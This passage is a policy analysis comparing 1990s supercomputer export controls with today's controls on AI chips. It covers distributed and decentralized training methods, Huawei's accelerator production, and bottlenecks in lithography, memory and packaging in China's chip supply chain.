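Communication between processors was also an obstacle to building an integrated machine. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), a joint American and Russian paper, pointed out that factories made the leading microprocessors by the hundred thousand and that a suitcase could hold hundreds. Intel's iPSC/860 supercomputer used such processors along with ordinary memory and disks. The hardest parts to obtain were Intel's own chips for routing messages between processors. Intel had also put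 hundreds of person-years into the system software, without which the hardware was nearly useless. In the early 1990s, then, the means of joining processors were easier to control than the processors themselves.

### How clusters overtook the thresholds

The case for ignoring clusters remained sound for about five years. In December 2000, GAO reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 Mtops from readily available parts, while buyers in China or Russia needed a license only for machines above 28,000 Mtops. GAO said this made controls on individual machines ineffective. Its technical evidence came largely from Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, which found that building a cluster had become much easier in three years. Joining the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost, the necessary software was widely available, and universities around the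 world taught students how to program clusters. An Indian facility on the US list of proliferation risks was advertising its own cluster design.

The 70,000 Mtops figure overstates what these clusters could do. Livermore estimated that they performed at most about a third as well as the best integrated parallel machines. If that ratio holds for machines with equal ratings, a 70,000 Mtops cluster performed about as well as a 23,000 Mtops integrated machine, which China could already buy without a license. GAO itself warned against multiplying one computer's rating by the number of computers. But clusters were cheap and improving quickly, so their performance would not have stayed below the license limit for long.

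Clusters still had limits. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said that operating one was harder than building it, because staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data by hand without a vendor's software. Livermore expected this difficulty to matter less in India and China, where skilled labor was cheap. Some tasks could not be divided, and a slow network was unsuitable for battlefield systems that need answers quickly. Industry experts estimated the market for the specialized machines that such tasks require at about 300 a year.

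GAO also asked whether the government could control the networking equipment instead. Most officials and company representatives thought this would be extremely difficult, because manufacturers in many countries sold it cheaply. The White House discussed clusters in its reports to Congress during 2000 but kept basing thresholds on the speed of single machines. According to GAO, the White House recognized in its January 2001 report that clustering would spread high performance to other countries. *US government throws in towel on computer export limits*, a news item reposted by LinuxSecurity, reported that the administration acknowledged it could do little to stop this. McLoughlin and Fergusson later defined a high-performance computer as either a single machine or a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers.

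### What a training run has to send

Developers already train every leading AI model on a cluster, so clustering clearly works for AI when the links are good. It is uncertain how poor the links and chips can be before it stops working. Developers divide the work in three ways, which they usually combine.

In data parallelism, each group of chips has a full copy of the model and trains on a different share of the text. Each group calculates a gradient, which specifies how every parameter should change, and the groups average their gradients before the next step. At each step, they therefore exchange one number per parameter.

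In tensor parallelism, several chips split the arithmetic of each layer of the model. Each chip has only a partial result until the chips combine their work. They do this about four times per layer, across the forward pass that makes a prediction and the backward pass that calculates the gradient.

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a block of consecutive layers, like a station on an assembly line. Each chip sends its results, called activations, only to the next chip, and corrections travel back the same way.

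The amounts differ greatly. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192 numbers, with each number taking up two bytes. Suppose one copy of it processes 4 million tokens (words or parts of words) at each step.

| Method | What crosses a link during one step | Amount | Time at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 8,192 numbers per token in each direction | 66 GB each way | 9 minutes |
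| Data | One number per parameter | 140 GB | 19 minutes |
| Tensor | 8,192 numbers per token, about 320 times | 21,000 GB | 47 hours |

Sending the 140 gigabytes takes about a third of a second over an H100's links to its neighbors, which carry 450 gigabytes per second in each direction. A site with 1,000 H100s would need about four seconds for this step's arithmetic. With a 1-gigabit-per-second connection to the other sites, its chips would be idle more than 99 percent of the time.

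Latency also hinders tensor parallelism, because the 320 exchanges happen one after another. If latency delays each one by 30 milliseconds, as it might between distant cities, the exchanges add almost ten seconds to every pass through the model, even with unlimited bandwidth. Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism within a server or rack and use the other two methods over longer distances.

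### Exchanging data less often

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which builds on data parallelism. Each of M sites starts from the same parameters, θ, and trains by itself for up to several hundred steps. It then sends the difference between the parameters it started with and the ones it has reached. The sites average these differences:

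Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

θₘ is the set of parameters at site m. A second optimizer treats the average as if it were a gradient, updates the shared model and sends it back to every site. If the sites in the example synchronize every 500 steps, the 19 minutes of communication comes to about 2 seconds per step.

This differs from ordinary training because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports small-scale results for a language model trained on two machines. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 34.1 with ordinary training, 35.4 with an exchange every 128 steps and 36.4 with one every 512. The data sent fell from 200,000 GB to 94 GB and 23.6 GB respectively. These reductions are about 17 times larger than skipping exchanges can explain, so the comparison with ordinary training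 probably exaggerates the savings. With four machines, exchanging every 128 steps gave a slightly better result than ordinary training, which suggests that some of the differences are noise.

The loss grows with the number of sites. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates from one set of experiments that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5. Eight equal sites would then do the work of a little over five. Extending that trend to 10,000 sites gives a factor of six, though nobody has tested it that far.

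Later versions reduce communication further. Streaming DiLoCo sends one fragment of the model at a time while training continues, and shortens each value to 4 bits. Epoch AI estimates the total reduction in bandwidth at about a hundredfold. In the example, 4-bit values would cut communication to 0.6 seconds per step, and the sites could do all of it in the background.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test so far. Eight groups of Google's own accelerators each train at their own pace, and a central program merges the updates that have arrived without waiting for slow or broken groups. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained this way on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8 on a set of text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training. The method also matched ordinary training for a model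 with 9 billion parameters, which is still small. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a framework for training models with more than 100 billion parameters on slowly connected clusters, but leading developers have not published a comparison with ordinary training at the scale of their best models.

The 2026 paper's most interesting result for export controls may be the one on mixed hardware. The researchers trained a model on two generations of chips, with the slowest groups running 18 percent behind the fastest, and then added random differences in speed. The model scored about as well as one trained with every group waiting for the others, and the chips were never idle. Chinese companies own a mix of domestic chips and chips bought under successive versions of the American rules. A method that tolerates uneven hardware would make this mix more useful, although two generations from one manufacturer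 are much easier to combine than chips from Nvidia and Huawei.

Anyone with good fiber between data centers needs few of these workarounds. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated a 1,000-kilometer optical link and found that a single wavelength of light could carry 52 billion 16-bit values per second, or 158 billion 5-bit values. Sending an update for a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 1.3 seconds at 16 bits and less than half a second at 5. Reddy's estimate that 5 bits are enough comes from a toy model with 22,000 parameters, and no one has measured how much precision a language model needs late in training. But even at 16 bits, the transfer is fast enough that distance would not stop a company or government with its own fiber from training a model across data centers.

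American companies have their own reasons to want to spread training across data centers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* argues that developers could train one leading model at several sites, each near a power plant with spare capacity, instead of finding several gigawatts in one place. According to Reddy, developers still normally trained large models in a single data center as of November 2026.

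### Training over the internet

Several small companies have tried training AI models with participants around the world connected by ordinary internet connections. The table compares their largest runs with Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI. Epoch AI lists its training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The computing figures use the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

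| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 8,000 times as many |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 times as many |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 times as many |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the largest of them worked. Anyone could join, and a program checked whether each participant's update improved the model before accepting it. Participants trained alone for 30 steps, then sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. They kept the rest and added it to the next round. This cut each update from 288 GB, at 32 bits per parameter, to about 2 GB. According to the podcast site Own Your Mind, participants had connections of 500 megabits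 per second and spent about 70 seconds communicating for every 20 minutes of computing.

The finished model was roughly as good as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster and released in 2023. It scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 65.6 for Meta's model, but did worse on two tests of common-sense reasoning. Meta trained on nearly twice as much text, but Covenant used newer, carefully filtered data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the slow connections. Size alone is also a poor guide to success. In the same evaluation, Consilience scored 24.2 on MMLU, where guessing gives about 25.

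Epoch AI estimates that decentralized training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest conventional runs. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks bandwidth is unlikely to prevent this, but doubts that the networks can collect enough chips. The largest network active in late 2025 had about a three-hundredth of the computing power of a leading data center. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project ever, could at its peak have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, a twenty-fifth of the total used to train Grok 4. A network with as much invested in it as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could manage a leading run, but companies with that much money can build an efficient data center instead.

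A government trying to get around export controls could order its companies to pool their data centers over dedicated fiber instead of depending on volunteers. That would remove the problems of trust and bandwidth, but the government would still need the chips.

### How much each site must hold

Low-communication training connects large machines over slow links, but it doesn't make a large machine out of weak ones. Every site in DiLoCo must have enough memory for the whole model. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameters, gradients and optimizer's records, so a model of 70 billion parameters needs about 1.1 terabytes. This is why each participant in Covenant-72B had to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which the United States keeps from China. A dozen H20s or 47 RTX 4090 gaming cards would also have enough memory.

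These methods are therefore a greater threat to limits on cluster size than to limits on chips. One limit on cluster size is BIS's November 2026 threshold for data centers serving Chinese companies, which equals about 760 H100s. A Covenant participant's eight B200s equal about a fortieth of that. If a customer rented eight data centers just under the limit, and BIS did not recognize that they were working as one, the customer could repeat the Covenant run in less than four days, allowing for the 1.5-fold loss. A run the size of Grok 4's would take nearly ten years. With a hundred such data centers and a correspondingly larger loss, it would still take more than a year, and renting that many would be hard to hide.

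In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers the same problem for a hypothetical international ban on large training runs. He suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the limit on their size, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or relying on intelligence agencies. The memory limit seems the best targeted, since each DiLoCo site needs enough memory to hold the model. Traffic would be a weak signal, because a Covenant participant uploaded 2 GB about every 20 minutes, an average of about 13 megabits per second, which is roughly the rate of one ultra-high-definition video stream.

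### Gaming cards and work that splits easily

With pipeline parallelism, no site has to hold the whole model, so the method suits gaming cards, which have little memory. It also works better as models grow, because doubling a model's width doubles the activations each station sends but quadruples the arithmetic it does. Pluralis Research, which specializes in this approach, has compressed activations up to a hundredfold. That would cut the 9 minutes in the earlier example to about 5 seconds. The company has trained a model with 8 billion parameters, and another with 7.5 billion on volunteers' machines.

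The remaining handicaps are serious. The RTX 4090 communicates with other cards through the computer's general-purpose slot at about 32 gigabytes per second in each direction, a fourteenth of the H100's speed. That gap is within the range Goodman and colleagues gave for workstation clusters in 1995. Matching the TPP of 100,000 H100s would take about 340,000 RTX 4090Ds, the Chinese version of the card, before counting any loss from communication. Home connections are much slower. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 by plain data parallelism, at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, would take 5,000 years.

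Such cards are much better suited to running a finished model than to training one. A 70-billion-parameter model fits on six 24-gigabyte cards at two bytes per parameter, with little room to spare, or on three or four at one byte. Copies of the model that serve different users don't need to communicate, so this is the kind of task at which workstation clusters excelled. Barnett notes that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

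Part of training has also come to resemble inference. In reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The attempts are independent, and machines can generate them with a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project, trained a 32-billion-parameter model over a decentralized network and used four times as much computing to generate attempts as to update the model. The more developers rely on this kind of training, the more of their work they can give to slow or scattered chips. However, the company behind INTELLECT-2 trained the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in one place.

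### More chips and more electricity

Unlike the internet projects, Huawei has spent heavily on links between chips. Its CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, uses thousands of optical connections to join 384 Ascend 910C accelerators across 16 racks, so that they behave much like a single machine. Each 910C is a pair of smaller chips in one package. The system can perform about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with about 180 quadrillion for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 much faster chips.

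Huawei's system uses more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's rack to get 1.7 times the speed. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, estimates that it draws about 560 kilowatts, against 145 for Nvidia's rack, or 2.3 times as much energy per operation. The extra energy use is tolerable because, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, it adds roughly $220,000 a year compared with Nvidia racks of the same total speed, and the system's hardware costs millions. H20 buyers face a similar trade-off. Nearly seven H20s match the TPP of one H100 and draw almost four times the power, but they are no harder to connect because the H20 has the same links as the H100.

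Soviet engineers tried the same thing with much less success. According to Goodman, Levin and colleagues, the engineers concentrated on parallel machines partly to compensate for slow components. The most powerful design to enter series production, the ten-processor Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, reached 94 million operations per second. Goodman and colleagues wrote that the Soviet program was notable for the variety of its designs but not for usable machines. Huawei is in a stronger position because its accelerator is only slightly weaker than the H200 and AI training is easier to divide among processors than most of the problems the Soviet machines were used for.

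In September 2025 Huawei announced the Atlas 950, a system with 8,192 of its next accelerators, for late 2026. In 2000, anyone with the money could enlarge a cluster by buying another thousand personal computers. Huawei can make up for slower accelerators by using more of them, but this requires more of the advanced chips and high-bandwidth memory that the controls make scarce. Huawei is therefore limited more by how many accelerators it can produce than by its skill at connecting them.

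## Who can make the chips, the memory and the machines that produce them

A designer such as Nvidia or Huawei lays out an accelerator's circuits. A chip factory, or fab, uses lithography machines to project the circuit pattern layer by layer onto a silicon disc called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. Memory makers stack thin memory dies to form HBM. A packaging plant then mounts the processor dies and the HBM on a densely wired base. At most of these steps, one to three companies supply nearly everything that the leading accelerators need, and none of them is Chinese. This is the best reason to expect controls on AI chips to last longer than the 1990s controls on computers did.

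### The case for controlling hardware

AI developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and computing hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that hardware is the easiest of these for governments to control.

Large amounts of AI hardware are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centers in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Hardware is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. An algorithm, by contrast, is easy to copy, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Hardware is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, and its supply chain is concentrated.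 The paper acknowledges that someone could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding one doesn't reveal what its owner is running.

Most of these properties do little to distinguish AI chips from the computers of 1995. The owner of a workstation could also stop other people from using it, and CTP measured its speed. Large clusters are easy to detect, but so were supercomputers that needed liquid cooling and their own rooms. The difference from the 1990s therefore depends mainly on how concentrated supply is.

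Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that the chip controls are already the beginnings of a non-proliferation regime, like the one for nuclear materials. Each civilian good that nuclear exporters agree to restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three, all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The controls also affect very little other trade, because leading AI chips make up less than 1 percent of advanced chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Belfield wants to turn the controls into a treaty that gives countries access to chips if they accept safety rules for AI.

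In one respect, the nuclear comparison makes chip controls look harder than they are. A state that obtains enough enriched uranium for a bomb has most of what it wanted, whereas a few thousand smuggled accelerators are a small fraction of what a leading developer uses. Belfield also says chips are hard to stockpile because they go out of date quickly, but a stockpile can still be useful for a year or two. Huawei has since relied largely on stockpiled foreign dies and memory to keep its production going through 2025 and into 2026.

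### Replacing the designer and the factory

Design is the easiest step to replace. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for data-center GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote, but Huawei, Cambricon, Baidu, Alibaba and other Chinese companies all design their own accelerators. Their software is further behind. Leading developers have used Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, for years, finding its faults and getting them fixed. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. Epoch AI reports in a 2026 study of Huawei's chips that DeepSeek tried to train a model on them, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

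Fabrication is much harder to replace. Taiwan's TSMC had about 90 percent of the world's contract manufacturing capacity for advanced chips in 2020, according to Sastry and colleagues, and Samsung had the rest. American rules forbid Chinese companies to have advanced AI chips made at foreign fabs, but Huawei got around this by ordering through an intermediary. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, says TSMC made nearly three million dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2023 and 2024. An examination of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's strongest chip of 2025, found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Its specifications approach the H100's on paper, but they are therefore weak evidence of what Chinese factories can do.

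The legal alternative is SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 wafers a month with its most advanced methods in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei's accelerators would need at most 20,000 of those monthly wafers, so SMIC's problem is the quality of the chips it can make rather than its capacity.

### Lithography and the controls on equipment

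The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with about a fourteenth of the wavelength of the deep ultraviolet light in the previous generation of machines. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines, and developing them took decades and billions of dollars. The older machines can print finer patterns than they were designed for if the fab exposes each layer several times, but this is slower and more expensive, and each extra exposure can introduce errors.

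The United States began restricting China's access to chipmaking equipment during the first Trump administration. In October 2022 it extended the controls to a wide range of advanced tools and to software needed to make leading chips, and other governments later joined. McGuire credits these controls with keeping SMIC at what the industry calls 7-nanometer technology, which TSMC used for Nvidia's A100 in 2020. (The names of these generations no longer refer to the size of anything on the chip.)

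SMIC has improved within that limit. Epoch AI estimates that N+3, SMIC's best process in mass production, fits 113 million transistors per square millimeter, half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC's next process, N+4, should increase density by about 20 percent. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold lead through 2030 because Chinese EUV machines probably won't be available before then.

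EUV machines have nearly all the qualities that made traditional supercomputers controllable. Each is about the size of a bus and costs well over $100 million. ASML sells a few dozen a year directly to a few chipmakers, and its own engineers install and maintain them. Older machines are harder to control because China already has many of them. Sastry and colleagues cite reports that Chinese companies accumulated equipment before the controls, and SemiAnalysis notes that Huawei is building its own fabs, only some of which are subject to the controls.

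Poor lithography reduces yield, the share of dies that work. If defects fall at random across the wafer, then

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimeter and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimeters. If 70 percent of these work, the same defect rate would leave only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter dies in working order. This probably explains why Huawei made its 2026 accelerator, the Ascend 950, from two dies of about 400 square millimeters instead of the 910C's two of about 665. By the same formula, yield would rise from 18 to 35 percent. The 70 percent is an assumption, and designers can rescue some faulty dies by switching off the damaged parts, but the effect of size is real. It came at the cost of speed, since the 950 is slower than the 910C.

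Production is also slow. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC and Huawei take about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, while TSMC takes about three months for similar work.

### Memory

SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make almost all the world's HBM. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) puts SK Hynix's share of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 50 percent, Samsung's at 33 percent and Micron's at 18 percent. The shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding.

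HBM is much harder to control than EUV machines. A stack is smaller than a postage stamp, and companies sell tens of millions of them, some through distributors. By the time the United States announced its HBM controls in December 2024, Chinese companies had been stockpiling for months. Epoch AI estimates that they acquired about 13 million stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips, and expects Huawei to run out of them in 2026. The controls therefore had little effect on production in their first year, and their main test is only now beginning.

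Huawei has also reduced its need for HBM by selling the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same processor dies. The 950DT has HBM or something close to it and can read 4 terabytes per second from memory. The 950PR can read 1.6 terabytes per second and probably uses a cheaper type of memory that Chinese companies already make in quantity for phones and laptops. Huawei intends the 950PR for prefill, which depends more on arithmetic than on memory bandwidth, so a data center can reserve its 950DTs for producing the answer. This eases the HBM shortage, although the 950PR is a poor substitute wherever bandwidth matters.

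China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is a serious competitor in ordinary memory. In the third quarter of 2026 it had 9 percent of world revenue from DRAM, the type of memory from which HBM is made, down from 10 percent in the previous quarter, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%*, 2026). Counterpoint also found that prices of ordinary DRAM had risen so steeply that HBM's share of the market was shrinking even as HBM sales nearly doubled. This gives CXMT a commercial reason to keep its production lines on ordinary memory, even if Huawei or the Chinese government would prefer that it make HBM.

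### Packaging

Packaging is the step where China needs the least help. TSMC packages Nvidia's chips with its own technology, but Chinese firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have built up a great deal of skill over decades of doing simpler packaging work for foreign companies. The United States has also left much packaging equipment uncontrolled.

Huawei's main plan for overcoming its lithography problem depends on this gap. The company wants to stack one processor die on top of another, which would double the number of transistors in a given area without printing them smaller. The two layers need a huge number of connections, and the best way to make them is hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads directly instead of using solder. Epoch AI lists eight kinds of tool for the process and finds that five are free of export controls. The control on a sixth, which etches vertical channels through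 the silicon, achieves little because it covers only one of the two suppliers. The American maker, Lam Research, cannot sell the tool freely to China, but its Japanese competitor, Tokyo Electron, can. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of hybrid bonding machines, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter.

Stacking makes the yield problem worse because both dies have to work. At the defect rate in the earlier example, about half of the two-layer phone chips would work, but under 2 percent of stacks made from 800-square-millimeter dies would. Huawei is starting with phone chips and does not plan a stacked Ascend until 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell stacked chips two years earlier, with much denser layers.

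### Few makers or few buyers?

Concentrated chip supply did not keep the controls of the 1990s effective. Nearly all the leading microprocessors of 1995 were American designs, including Intel's i860 and Pentium, Sun's SPARC and Digital's Alpha. The main exception was the transputer, a British chip with built-in links that made it easy to combine with others. Yet laboratories in Russia, China and India, the three countries Goodman and colleagues examined, were building parallel computers from these chips. Russia's Kvant institute sold a machine with 32 i860s. Chinese institutes used transputers, i860s and signal processors from Texas Instruments. India had no suitable chip factories, and Goodman and colleagues took its success as proof that a country could build advanced computers without a strong chip industry.

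Workstation microprocessors were harder to control than custom parts because of their market. In their 1994 paper, Goodman and colleagues wrote that the world bought about 500,000 workstations a year. Owners replaced a broken microprocessor instead of sending it for repair, so the manufacturer had no later contact with it. Companies made fewer custom parts, sold them to fewer customers and offered no ready substitute.

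AI accelerators are hard to replace with another product, but they are not rare. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million in 2026, about twelve times the number of workstations sold each year in the early 1990s. According to the 1995 study, tracking became difficult somewhere between 200 units and several thousand, so by that standard there are far too many accelerators to track.

AI chips are easier to track because a few companies buy most of them. According to Epoch AI's data on chip ownership, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These companies put the chips in their own data centers and have no reason to resell new ones. But the rest of the market is very large compared with what China makes. If other buyers took 29 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output, they would receive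 nearly eight times as much computing power as Huawei will produce that year. Their share of Nvidia's chips is probably higher, because the 71 percent includes many chips that Google and Amazon designed themselves.

Having few buyers therefore helps most with tracking finished chips, while having few makers helps most with limiting what a rival can produce for itself. Barnett considers new production much easier to monitor than chips already distributed, because only a few factories are involved. Controls on chips and controls on chipmaking equipment also depend on each other. Restricting equipment would have achieved little against India in 1992, because Indian engineers could buy the processors they needed. It matters for China now because China can't freely buy the best accelerators and has to make its own.

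China is much better placed to make its own chips than Russia was, because its industry is closer to the frontier than the Soviet one ever was. According to the 1994 paper, the Soviet industry never reliably mass-produced chips with more than about 30,000 transistors, at a time when Western manufacturers were putting over a million on a chip, more than 30 times as many. SMIC trails TSMC by a factor of two in transistor density. But China's industry has to do far more of the work itself than the computer builders of the 1990s did.

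### How many chips China makes

Estimates of Huawei's production vary several-fold, even for a year that is already over:

| Source | Ascend chips in 2025 | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 (all Chinese AI chips) | |
| SemiAnalysis, cited by McGuire | 200,000 to 300,000 | |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, cited by McGuire | 300,000 to 400,000 | |
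| McGuire's main scenario | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire's high scenario | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

McGuire thought 800,000 Huawei chips was a very aggressive assumption for 2025, but a year later it was Epoch AI's central estimate. The Commerce Department's figure was 200,000, which may have left out chips with foreign parts. Anyone who relied on that figure would have badly underestimated Huawei's sales.

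Epoch AI arrived at its 2026 figure by working out how many chips Huawei could supply with memory:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Cheaper memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

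The total matches what Huawei expects to ship, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. The individual rows are less certain. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative because it infers the amounts from unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue. The domestic HBM figure is also uncertain. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the supplier. The 950DT was not due until the last quarter of the year, so some of these 240,000 chips may arrive in 2027.

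To compare Huawei with Nvidia, Epoch AI converts every chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its arithmetic speed by the H100's. Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's 5.9 million chips equal 23 million. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but their combined computing power is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the upper end of the range. McGuire's high scenario gave a similar result, 5 percent in 2025 and 4 percent in 2026, even though he assumed more chips.

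Neither figure covers China's other chipmakers. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reported that Chinese companies together had delivered 1.65 million AI GPUs as Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60 percent. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80 percent of the computing power China produces, which would put the national total for 2026 at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of Nvidia's output. Including the accelerators that Google, Amazon and AMD sell or use would also raise the American total.

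The comparison also depends on the measure. The Ascend 950DT has half the H100's arithmetic speed but slightly more memory bandwidth, so comparing arithmetic speed alone favors Nvidia. However, Huawei's software is weaker, so its customers get less out of their chips' speed. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performed 60 percent as well as an H100.

### What happens when the stockpile runs out

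Epoch AI also estimated what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It used SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will raise the number of wafers it starts for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028, and assumed that Huawei gets between 65 and 75 percent of the result. It then split Nvidia's lead into two parts:

lead in computing power = lead in usable HBM × lead in computing power per gigabyte of HBM

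This comes to about 200 for 2026 (73 × 2.7) and about 100 for 2028 (11 × 9). China is likely to make rapid progress on memory, but Nvidia's chips will improve so much that Huawei gains little ground. Measured by memory bandwidth instead, Huawei's domestic output would rise from 1.4 to 3.2 percent of Nvidia's over the same period.

These percentages understate China's independence because they leave out the 950PR, which needs no HBM. Adding its 750,000 units to the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM gives about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or roughly 2 percent of Nvidia's output. That is still very small, but four times the figure for the HBM chips alone. Huawei's roadmap shows no further chips like the 950PR, though a continued shortage could change that.

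Epoch AI considered a deliberately optimistic case for 2030, in which China makes 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. Such forecasts could easily be wrong, and some Chinese plans have already moved faster than expected. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper *Global Times*, reported that Huawei had brought forward its next accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027. But an error of a year or two would not close a gap this large. The 1995 forecasts also concerned machines that were already on sale and spreading, whereas these depend on factories and tools that China mostly has yet to build.

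Eighteen million H100-equivalents is nearly 80 percent of what Nvidia will sell in 2026. A country that could make that many would no longer need imports to compute on the scale that leading American companies do today, though those companies might be far ahead by then.

### Would China have built the industry anyway?

Critics argue that the controls create the competitor they are meant to hold back. Without Nvidia's best chips, Chinese companies have to buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on developing better chips and learn from its customers' complaints. According to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, told the company's annual conference that export controls had forced it to build a domestic supply chain. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, while Nvidia's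 chief executive said that the company's share of the Chinese accelerator market had fallen to zero.

Others reply that China was pursuing independence in chips long before October 2022, as Sastry and colleagues note. The 1995 Stanford study describes Chinese national programs to build a computer industry that had begun about fifteen years earlier. It also offers some evidence against the idea that denying a country technology produces strong competitors. China at the time concentrated its money on products it could export and imported the technology it could not make well. The controls kept it from importing supercomputers, and its own were not good enough to sell, so its supercomputer work was limited to modest, scattered projects at a dozen or so institutes.

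China evidently builds substitutes even for products that nobody is withholding, though fear of future controls may be part of the reason. Chinese companies could buy ordinary DRAM from South Korea and the United States throughout the rise of CXMT, a Chinese DRAM maker, yet CXMT still reached about a tenth of the world market. Naura, a Chinese equipment maker, unveiled a hybrid bonding machine in March 2026 although foreign models remained on sale.

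Beijing's response to the relaxation of the controls supports the same conclusion. After Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, Chinese companies had to wait months for their own government's permission to order it, and could then order it only for certain institutions and uses. McGuire had dismissed China's earlier refusal of the H20 as a negotiating tactic, but that explanation is less convincing now that Beijing has also restricted the H200, the much better chip it was supposedly negotiating for. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, attributed the two companies' growing market share to the government's drive for self-reliance as well as to geopolitics.

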